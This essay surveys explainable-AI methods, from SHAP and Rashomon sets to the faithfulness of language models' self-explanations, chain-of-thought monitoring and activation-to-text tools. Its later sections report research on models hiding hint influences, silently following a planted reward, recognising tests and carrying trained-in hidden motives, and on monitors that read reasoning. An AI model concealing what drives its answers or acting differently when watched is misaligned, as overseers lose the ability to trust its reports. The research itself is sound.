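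Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict has no general solution. Méloux and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can have all the properties people would intuitively want across broad classes of models. At the first bank, for example, one might want each input's share to equal the drop in the penalty if that problem went away, and also want the shares to add up to the total penalty. The first requirement gives shares of 10 and 10, which breaks the second because the total penalty is only 10. At the second bank, which adds 5 points for each problem, shares of 5 and 5 meet both requirements. So the theorem still allows an attribution to work well on a simple model.

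n-Shapley values extend SHAP by giving shares to combinations of up to n inputs as well as to single inputs. With n = 1 they are the ordinary SHAP values, and n = 2 adds pairs. Another theorem, which Jessica Hullman describes in her account of Ulrike von Luxburg's talk, is that the explanation recovers the model exactly if n is at least as large as the largest group of inputs that interact in the model.

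For the first bank, n = 2 is enough. The late payment gets 0, the debt gets 0, and the pair gets 10. For the second bank, the values are 5, 5 and 0. The two models had the same SHAP explanation, but now their explanations differ. However, if a model has 20 inputs that all interact, a complete explanation has more than a million terms, which ordinary SHAP compresses into 20 numbers. According to Hullman, von Luxburg argues that the guarantee is useful mainly for models simple enough not to need explaining. That seems right for image and language models. A credit model with a few strong interactions is between these extremes, and a short list of pairs might explain it in a way that is both readable and nearly exact.

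### How far better methods and controls help

Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that many of these failures are specific to certain methods and that researchers have found ways to fix them. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed the original tests for heat maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of its new image classifier, HiT, greatly changed the heat maps. Comparing probes with random networks eliminated some false findings and left others in place. Counting the words that activate a feature distinguished trained language models from random ones when the usual score did not.

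Méloux and colleagues respond that most of these repairs are statistical controls, which researchers introduced one method at a time, and they want to make such controls routine. The controls often take little compute, since some null models require no retraining and only one extra run of the network. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. They also point out that interpretability researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can observe and change every part of a network.

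Non-identifiability is harder to fix, because a control can show that several explanations fit but not which one is right. One option is to change the model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* proposes designing models so that faithfulness is easy to measure, or training them so that the explanations become faithful. Another option is to make weaker claims. Biderman, Khan and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), cite a study by Tigges and colleagues that followed circuits across training stages and model sizes. The general mechanisms stayed the same, but the details of how each model implemented them varied. *Position* also cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that sparse autoencoders can learn different features when only their random starting point changes. A claim that a language model uses a certain general mechanism may therefore be easier to support than a claim about the exact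 neurons or features involved.

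## Does an explanation of the model say anything about the world?

An engineer who knew exactly how a model works would still have to take the second step of drawing conclusions about the world from it. That step can fail even when the model is very accurate and the explanation is entirely faithful.

### Three models of one greenhouse

Suppose plants in a greenhouse grow faster when it is warmer. Let X1 be the temperature, X2 the reading on a display that always shows the temperature correctly, and Y = 2·X1 the growth, all measured as differences from their averages. Three analysts fit models to the same records and get 2·x1, 2·x2 and x1 + x2. The two inputs are always equal, so the three models make identical predictions for every day on record.

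On a day when both inputs are 1, each model predicts 2. SHAP divides that 2 between the inputs, and there are two ways to fill in an input that it has not yet revealed. One is to vary the inputs independently, as if the display had nothing to do with the temperature. The missing input then averages zero, and for a weighted sum the credit of input i is simply

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its average. The other way is to respect the correlation, so that a temperature of 1 implies a display of 1. Revealing either input first then raises the expected output from 0 to 2, and revealing the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each input gets 1, whatever the weights are.

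| Model | Inputs varied independently | Correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | (2,0) | (1,1) |
| 2·x2 | (0,2) | (1,1) |
| x1 + x2 | (1,1) | (1,1) |

The middle column describes each model correctly. The last column gives the display some credit for the output of the model 2·x1, even though that model never uses the display. But (1,1) is a reasonable description of the records, because either number alone predicts growth perfectly.

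A grower cannot learn from either column that heating the greenhouse helps the plants but tampering with the display does not. The result (2,0) happens to match those facts, but an analyst who had fitted 2·x2 would have reported (0,2) with exactly the same accuracy.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued for years about which version of SHAP is right. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend varying the inputs independently in almost all cases, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that varying them independently runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a warm greenhouse with a cold display.

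Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. A refused loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should vary the inputs independently. To test this, they trained a model of loan default and reset each applicant's inputs to the average, one at a time, starting with those ranked as contributing most to the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster when the independent version supplied the ranking. This result follows from the definition of that version, because in their type of model, resetting an input changes the score by exactly the credit the version gives it. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition but adds little evidence for it.

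A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares little about any particular model. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a weighted sum that sets most weights to zero and tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations found more of the 40 genes, because it also gave credit to genes to which the lasso had given zero weight. Switching to a model that spreads weight across correlated genes had a similar effect and took seconds instead of six hours.

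An explanation that is "true to the data" in this sense reflects the data's correlations. In the greenhouse, it would list both the temperature and the display as things to test. That list is useful if someone then runs the tests, but misleading if someone reads it as a description of the model. In another of their examples, a model predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and SHAP assigned credit to body mass index, which was not an input. An auditor could use this kind of explanation to spot a stand-in for a forbidden input such as race, but it could also wrongly suggest that a model uses race, as Rudin warned.

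### Rashomon sets

The greenhouse has far more than three perfect models. Any model of the form a·x1 + (2 − a)·x2 fits just as well, including 5·x1 − 3·x2, in which a higher display reading seems to slow growth. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, define the Rashomon set as

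R = { h : M(h) ≥ M(h₀) − ε }

Here M is a measure of performance such as accuracy, h₀ is the best model found, and ε is the loss of performance the analyst will tolerate.

Exact copies are rare in real data, but near-substitutes are common. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The models differed only in the patients used for training and in how strongly training pushed the weights towards zero. Average accuracy differed by 0.21 percentage points between the strong and weak settings. Yet across 100 random divisions of the patients, the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes 73 times under the strong setting and never under the weak one. The gene CCK was among them twice under the strong setting and 87 times under the weak one.

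Biologists often deal with this by averaging the importance scores over all the settings they tried. Bensmail simulated the practice and found that 41 of the 50 genes on the resulting list also appeared on the list from a single model. That model, and so most of the reported genes, depended mainly on where the researcher had centred the range of settings (the rank correlation was 0.92), which most researchers would consider a technical detail. With a conventional range, HMGCS2 never appeared in 50 simulated reports.

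An analyst can also make such choices on purpose, by picking among equally accurate models for the explanation they give. This is called X-hacking. To measure the opportunity for it, Woźnica and colleagues find the input that is among the k most important in the largest share of near-best models, and subtract that share from 1. At a score of 0.6, even that input is in the top k for only 40% of the models. Across 28 datasets, the automated model builder H2O gave less stable explanations than its rival AutoGluon. Manipulation still seems possible at a score of 0, although Woźnica and colleagues write that it is not. A score of 0 requires only that one input be in the top k for every near-best model, so an analyst could still choose among different accounts of the other inputs.

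It is more honest to report how an input's importance varies across the whole set of models. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) reviews several methods for doing this. For the three greenhouse models, the credit for temperature would range from 0 to 2, so readers could see that the records are not enough to determine how much temperature matters.

### How often researchers take the step, and how often it fails

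*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) examines how business researchers use SHAP and LIME. For the 2026 revision, they reviewed 181 papers, 94% of which used SHAP. They counted a paper as misusing the tool if it treated explanations of predictions as evidence about real outcomes, such as by concluding from SHAP values what makes hotel guests satisfied. They found misuse in 42.5% of all the papers and 16.1% of the 56 in leading journals, which implies a rate of about 54% among the rest.

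Human readers and a language model both classified the papers, and the researchers re-examined every disagreement. The standard was strict in some ways, such as requiring a paper to also base practical recommendations on the explanations. But it did not require a causal claim. Saying that an input "is associated with" the outcome was enough, and some claims of that kind may be true.

To find out how often such claims would be wrong, Wang and colleagues needed data with a known answer. They simulated 81 datasets, each with 5,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome, covering every combination of four factors:

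- 10, 20 or 30 inputs
- a correlation setting of 0, 0.5 or 1 between one input and another
- 0, 5 or 10 squared terms in the true formula
- 0, 5 or 10 terms that multiply two inputs.

For each dataset they tried many kinds of model, kept the best one, and compared its explanations with the true formula in two ways.

**Direction** is whether an input raises or lowers the outcome. The test shifts one input of one case and holds the others fixed. If the shift raises the true outcome, the credit the tool gives that input should rise too. The score is the share of shifts in which the outcome and the credit move the same way, so guessing would score about 0.5.

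**Strength** asks whether the tool ranks the inputs correctly. The test applies the same tool to the fitted model and to the true formula, and compares the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σdⱼ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of inputs and dⱼ is the difference between input j's two ranks. Identical rankings score 1. With ten inputs, swapping the most important one with the fifth gives 0.81.

Both tools scored well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME, but each did badly on some datasets. On the worst ones, SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5. LIME's direction score also fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A researcher with real data does not know the true formula, so they cannot tell from the explanation whether theirs is one of the bad cases.

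More accurate models had better explanations. An extra 5 percentage points of accuracy went with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score. But accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, all within 3 percentage points of each other in accuracy, and ranked the inputs by SHAP. In one dataset with 20 inputs, the same input came 1st for one model and 11th for another.

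Correlation between inputs harmed the explanations most. At the highest setting, one input is an exact copy of another, so a third of the datasets contain the greenhouse problem by design. The failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often SHAP misleads people who use real business data. In other respects the simulation made the tools' task easier, since the models had access to every input in the true formula and the noise was low.

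Disagreement among good models about which inputs matter was a useful warning sign. For each dataset, the researchers compared the ten models' importance rankings in pairs and averaged the results. This average agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with SHAP's strength score but only 0.33 with its direction score, so it is a much weaker check on whether an input helps or hurts. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless for judging the ranking (a correlation of 0.09).

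Agreement between models can't prove that a ranking is right, because all the models might depend on the same misleading pattern. Averaging the explanations of the ten models didn't remove the failures either. Wang and colleagues report in their main text that averaging improved SHAP's direction score, but in their appendix they report that it made the score significantly worse.

They conclude that researchers should use these tools to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. In one of their examples, Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find factors that might help restaurants survive, then estimated the effects with a method designed for causal questions.

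### Why better models and explanations do not close the gap

Oh and Jin argue that the problem remains even as models become more accurate and explanations more faithful. They use a study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch, which confirmed that the networks did use the markers. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers helped to tell the sources apart. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

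In that case a test on new data exposed the fault. But suppose sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital that anyone can test. A network that detects position will then pass every test, as will one that detects the disease. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two networks, but no such patient will appear in the records, however many are collected. Someone has to create the case, for example by positioning every patient the same way, and to do that they must already suspect that position matters. That suspicion has to come from knowledge about hospitals. Neither accuracy, which compares predictions with outcomes, nor faithfulness, which compares an explanation with a model, can provide it.

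### Questions a fitted model can answer

This argument concerns claims about mechanisms, but Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, show that scientists can still use a model to answer another kind of question about the world. They distinguish auditing a model, which means checking it against what people already know or require, from inference, which means trying to learn about the world from it. An auditor may want to see what the model does with impossible inputs, whereas a scientist should start with a question about the world and ask whether even the best possible model would be enough to answer it.

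In their example, a researcher wants to know how students' language skills relate to their mathematical skills. She has student grades from Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20, and a neural network that predicts the mathematics grade from all the available inputs.

1. **State the question precisely.** What mathematics grade Y should one expect from a student with a given Portuguese grade Xp? In symbols, this is E[Y | Xp].
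2. **Check that the best possible model could answer it.** If training penalises squared errors, the best possible model m gives the average outcome for every combination of inputs. The answer is then E[m(X) | Xp], the average of its predictions over students who have that Portuguese grade.
3. **Turn this into a calculation that works for any model.** It should change only slightly when the model does, so that a nearly perfect model gives a nearly correct answer.
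4. **Estimate it from the data.** Some grades are rare, so the researcher adds copies of each record with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to 3 points, on the assumption that grades are about that noisy. She then averages the network's predictions at each grade.
5. **Work out the uncertainty.** The network differs from the best possible model (model error), and the average comes from a limited number of students (estimation error).

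The researcher can be confident in her estimate for students with Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range, the true value could be far from her estimate, mostly because of model error. Her margin of error also depends on the assumption that the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that the models it would produce from many different samples average out to the best possible model. Freiesleben and colleagues say nobody can test this assumption.

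In the greenhouse, the equivalent question is how much growth to expect when the display is at 1. On every such day the temperature is also 1, so all three models give the correct answer, 2. Their attributions differ because SHAP with independent inputs evaluates the models at combinations of inputs that never occur, and the records don't determine what would happen there. A scientist can avoid this part of the Rashomon problem by asking only about cases that the data cover.

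Importance scores also need a precise question. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, work out what a non-zero score implies about the world. These are four of the scores they cover:

| How the score removes an input | A non-zero score implies that the input | Provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle it among the cases | is informative by itself | it is independent of the other inputs among cases with the same outcome |
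| Shuffle it, but keep its relation to the other inputs | adds information to the others | no further condition |
| Retrain the model without it | adds information to the others | both models are the best possible |
| Train a model on it alone | is informative by itself | that model is the best possible |

If the condition in the first row fails, an irrelevant feature can seem important. Suppose X1 and Y each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, X2 is a copy of X1, and neither feature has anything to do with Y. The model x1 − x2 always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction, and its average squared error is 1. Shuffling X1 breaks the match between the copies and raises the error to 3, so X1 gets an importance of 2. Ewald and colleagues saw this happen in a model they trained on simulated data, whose terms included 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2.

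A score of zero can mislead too. A greenhouse model retrained without the temperature loses no accuracy, because it can use the display instead, and vice versa. Someone who used only that score would conclude that neither number matters. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, therefore want researchers to define "irrelevant" before they choose a method. The display is informative by itself, redundant once the temperature is known, essential to the model 2·x2, and irrelevant as a cause.

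### Why causal claims need more

The researcher in the school example has found an association. Whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's mathematics is a different question, because a third factor, such as help from parents, could raise both grades. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define the causal effect of an input as

Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

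where "do" means that someone sets the input to that value instead of waiting to observe it. They compare this effect with importance for prediction in five simple causal structures.

| Input's place in the world | Important for prediction? | Would changing it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Shares a cause with the outcome, and the model has that cause as an input | No | No |
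| Cause that works entirely through another input | No | Yes |
| Effect of the outcome | Yes | No |
| Effect of both the outcome and another input | Yes | No |

In lending, a model may ignore a cause of default or rely on something that doesn't cause it. If losing a job leads to default only by causing late payments, a model that already has the late payments as an input doesn't need the job loss to predict default, although preventing job losses would prevent defaults. A letter from a debt collector predicts default very well, but stopping the letters would not get the bank its money back.

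Freiesleben and colleagues describe some conditions under which a predictive model can still reveal a causal effect. The most useful case is when the analyst has recorded a set of other variables Z that accounts for every common cause of the input and the outcome, and that contains nothing the input itself affects. Then

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ P(z) · E[Y | X = x, Z = z]

where the sum runs over the values of Z. An accurate model can supply the last term, and the rest is averaging. But the data alone cannot show that Z is complete. The input must also vary among cases with the same Z, and in the greenhouse it does not, because the display never changes unless the temperature does. The grower could solve that by setting the display to the wrong number for a few weeks and measuring the plants.

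Flaxman and colleagues try to estimate causal effects without such an experiment. They trained a network to estimate the effects directly from a table of data, using simulated datasets whose causal effects they knew. On new simulated data with simple linear relationships, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.62 for a method based on plain correlations. When the simulations included hidden common causes, the network's correlation fell to 0.74. Its accuracy also depends on how closely the real world resembles the simulations. If several causal structures would produce the same table, the network in effect averages the effects they imply, weighting each structure by how common it was in the training data.

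## When the model explains itself in words

A language model can explain its answers in fluent prose without any separate tool. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A bank that used such a model to assess loan applications could send each refused applicant a paragraph written by the model to explain the decision. The paragraph would probably read better than a list of penalty points, but the bank would have less reason to believe it. SHAP calculates its numbers by running the model on altered inputs, whereas the paragraph need not depend on any such check.

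### Why fluent reasons need not be the real ones

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, which includes many explanations. Developers then train it to produce responses that people rate highly or that reach a correct result. Neither stage compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer. The model can therefore learn to give the reasons a sensible person would give, like the program in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, which learned from justifications written by people.

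*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds two difficulties. The model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to a record of how it reached the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the explanation may not concern the decision the model would have made without that request.

Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model generates each word based on the words before it. But the answer may not depend on that reasoning, and the reasoning can leave out something else that affected the answer.

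### The hint test

Researchers can check for such omissions without looking inside the model:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to C.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose the hint changes the model's answers to 60 of 100 questions, and 15 of those 60 explanations (25%) mention it. The tester also has to repeat the first step, because language models can answer the same question differently on different runs. If 6 of the 100 answers would have changed to C without the hint, about 6 of the 60 changes were not caused by it.

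Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always A. Models then tended to choose A for the new question too, and the reasons they wrote did not mention the pattern.

Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models that had learned, by trial and error, to reason at length before answering. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate for such models below 20%. That is true of many combinations of model and hint, but both averages are higher.

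Reading a model's whole chain of thought may add little when predicting whether a hint will work. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which a probe of the model's activations, run before the model had written a word, predicted this as well as a second language model that read all the reasoning. A probe run after the reasoning did better than the second model. The early probe's success does not prove that the model had already settled on its answer, since a probe can detect information that a network never uses. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

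Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added to its instructions a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They hadn't asked the model to explain its answer, so the omission is less misleading than a false explanation, but a user would still have no way to tell what caused the mistake.

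An explanation that fails the hint test has left out a cause the tester already knew about. Passing shows only that the explanation mentioned that cause, and it might still omit others. A bank's examiner would therefore have to run the test separately for each influence that seemed worth checking, such as an applicant's surname or a colleague's remark in the file.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

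The hint test shows that an explanation is incomplete, but not what the model did instead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) includes an example in which Anthropic researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that the model reached 95 by combining two parallel calculations. One roughly estimated the total, and the other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

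When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a correct way to do the sum, but it is not how the model did it. Such a mismatch can arise without any intent to mislead, because the model learned to add and learned to describe addition from different kinds of evidence. One sum cannot show how common these mismatches are, but it does show that a model can give a correct answer and explain it with a valid method that it did not use.

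### Reasoning that the model needs

A model can add two small numbers without writing out its steps, but in a long multiplication it may have to write down intermediate results to use them later. Its chain of thought is then part of the calculation, and some researchers argue that this kind of reasoning is much more trustworthy.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether models needed their written reasoning by cutting it short or removing steps. If the answer stays the same, the missing text was probably unnecessary. They found signs that the reasoning might be unfaithful, especially in larger models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* instead inserts errors and checks whether they carry through the rest of the text. If a wrong partial product in a multiplication leads to a wrong total, the model was using what it had written. The paper concludes that the causal role of written reasoning depends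 on the task's difficulty.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025), who note that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well. Anthropic's hint experiment seems to contradict this, because the models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. But a hint that states the answer removes the need for reasoning, even on a hard question. If the hint instead gave the answer only as the result of a ten-step calculation, a model that had to write out those steps would reveal that it was using the hint.

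This is a good argument for reading chains of thought to catch behaviour that requires a lot of reasoning. It does not apply to a simple bias, such as a preference for applicants with certain surnames, which a model can act on without writing any steps. Even when a model needs the text, it may not use it in the way a reader would understand it. Levy and colleagues suggest treating a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state", more like a calculator's memory than a message to someone. Most tests judge a response as a whole, so they do not establish which steps mattered.

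The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidence from 2025 that a model must write out its reasoning to do a certain task may therefore not apply to a newer model.

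### Using an explanation without trusting it

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual tests can settle how faithful self-explanations are. Many tests delete the words listed as important in an explanation and check whether the model's answer changes. But language models are sensitive to trivial edits, and removing a comma can change an answer, so an irrelevant word could look important. Models can also keep an answer for the wrong reasons. For example, some still label a review positive or negative after every word that expresses an opinion is deleted. The test arguably succeeds in this case, because an explanation based on those words is wrong if the answer does not depend on them.

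Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations partly by whether they help people act. A doctor could ask a model for the evidence for and against several diagnoses, check it against the patient's records, and make the decision. The arguments can be sound even if they had no influence on the model's answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong here, because the doctor relies on claims about the patient, which the records can confirm. The warning does apply to someone refused a loan, who needs to know how the model reached its decision.

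The borrower could treat the explanation as a prediction. If the model writes that it refused the loan because of a high debt ratio, the bank can lower the ratio in the file and run the model again. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave this measure aside, but it can be used without deciding whether the model has any insight into itself. If the model refuses again, lowering the ratio does not get this applicant the loan, though debt may still have played a part, as with the bank's duplicate checks for late payments.

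### Translating activations into text

When a model computes something without writing it down, the evidence has to come from its activations. The tool that helped Anthropic trace replies in the wrong language, a natural language autoencoder, pairs a describer of activations with a rebuilder, both of them modified copies of the model. Training rewards the describer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result as

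FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average activation. The score, called the "fraction of variance explained", is 1 if the rebuilt activation matches the original perfectly and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average. The tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To make the descriptions readable from the start, the researchers first train both copies on about half a million guesses that another model, Claude, makes from the text itself. But the score could still be excellent if every description were false. If the describer wrote "a bakery" whenever the text was about dogs, the rebuilder could learn to turn "a bakery" back into the activation for dogs.

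*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested something close to this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The tool started from guesses that Claude had been asked to make false, and was then trained as usual. It scored 0.68, even though 99.3% of its claims about the text were false. A tool that started from honest guesses scored 0.70, but training reduced the share of its claims that were true from 21% to 7.6%.

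A few true details may explain the high scores. The last part of a description usually quotes the word where the tool took the activation, and Claude tended to quote that word correctly even when told to lie. A tool trained on the last part alone scored 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way, like the imaginary bakery.

In another, more encouraging experiment, they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial guess. Training soon removed it, presumably because a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation. But training may still keep a false statement if it carries such information.

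The researchers used only one small, fairly old model. Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 made more accurate claims about the text. Of its claims, 64% were true when they concerned the text's theme, 28% when they concerned people or things named in the text, and 24% when they concerned details. Yet its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so the score is a poor guide to accuracy even among honest tools.

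### Checking the translations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and the rebuilt activations became only slightly worse. This result makes a code hidden in the exact wording unlikely. The test would not detect the bakery problem, because if the copies used "a bakery" to mean dogs, the French translation of "a bakery" could still mean dogs to them.

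A reader can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but not a claim about what the model was doing with it, so the researchers looked for independent evidence for the second kind. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a program they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before running the program and had used that result. A separate method, which traces how features affect an answer, supported this. It showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the question, and that this feature outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not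 that it had planned to deceive.

The researchers also returned to the model that gave even numbers for a reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the edit to steer the model, as they had with the carrot couplet. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than only making certain words more likely.

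It is harder to check whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, which matters because the model might behave differently in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions contained signs of this recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe the true rate, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect it. When they rewrote eleven tests to look more like ordinary requests, the signs became less common or stayed level in every case. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the tool found signs of recognition less often than the model stated it in its own writing. The researchers had sampled only 50 points in each long response. They recommend using the figures to compare tests, not to estimate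 how often a model recognises one.

In another trial, AI investigators tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. When they had no access to the training data, they succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. The descriptions gave them useful leads, but most investigations still failed.

Other tools leave less room for invented explanations. The Jacobian lens uses a fixed calculation at each layer to turn an activation into a list of words, based on how small changes in activations affect what comes later, but some of those words can still be misleading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an early version of an improved lens that discards noisy data and filters out spurious words. They report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Wang, He and colleagues (2026),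 in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, apply a similar calculation to each word of a chain of thought and train a classifier on the results to detect where the written reasoning departs from the computation. Because the classifier learns from labelled examples, researchers must still decide which reasoning was faithful before they can train it.

The tool with the longer output writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation, so applying it to the whole of a long conversation is impractical. Even so, Lindsey reports that Anthropic now checks models in use with monitors based on methods for translating activations into text. His team has found this approach more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, but does not yet consider it reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

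## Can people tell a faithful explanation from a convincing one?

Researchers can check an explanation by altering a model's inputs or activations, but most people who receive one can only read it. Testing whether they would notice an unfaithful explanation is hard, because the experimenter must first know how the model reached its output. Most experiments instead measure whether people accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, which is easier to test. That is a different skill, since a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation, and a right answer can come with reasons the model never used.

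### Recognising what the model did

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, compared readers' beliefs with a model's behaviour. They took the reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for school mathematics problems. They deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Then 80 people answered 50 questions each, picking from four earlier sentences the only one that had influenced a marked sentence.

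Participants scored 29% on average, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. People who took longer did no better. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

One question suggests a reason for these low scores. In a problem about someone who runs 60-metre sprints, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model went on to something else. A reader might instead choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but deleting that one made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the length in the problem itself. The test therefore shows that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, which matters to anyone who monitors a model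 by reading its reasoning, but it doesn't show that they misunderstood where the model got its facts.

People's ratings are also a poor guide to faithfulness. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked participants whether an explanation had helped them understand how an AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 57% of the reasoning that the model had written before answering, but for 83% of the arguments that a different model had written afterwards to defend the answer. If researchers chose methods by ratings like these, the field would drift towards methods whose explanations appeal to people, as Herman predicted. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

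*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), a master's thesis, reports that eight people rated the faithfulness of explanations for hate-speech labels, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the explanations' "true" faithfulness. However, the thesis measured "true" faithfulness by comparing each explanation with the words that human annotators had marked, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

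Even a faithful explanation may be hard to read. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested BagNet, an image classifier that makes a heat map for each possible answer and picks the answer whose map has the highest total, so the maps are part of the calculation. Participants saw four of these maps for a picture of a bird and had to identify the one for the model's answer. They only needed to find the map with the most red and the least blue, but they succeeded 50% of the time when the model's answer was right and 30% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing.

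### Catching wrong answers

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Relying on an AI appropriately means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. But people can make more good decisions without getting better at telling them apart. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a loan officer can't tell when. If the officer follows it in 60% of cases at random, they will accept correct advice or reject incorrect advice in 56% of cases (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). If an explanation persuades them to follow it in 80% of cases, the figure rises to 68%, although they still can't recognise a mistake.

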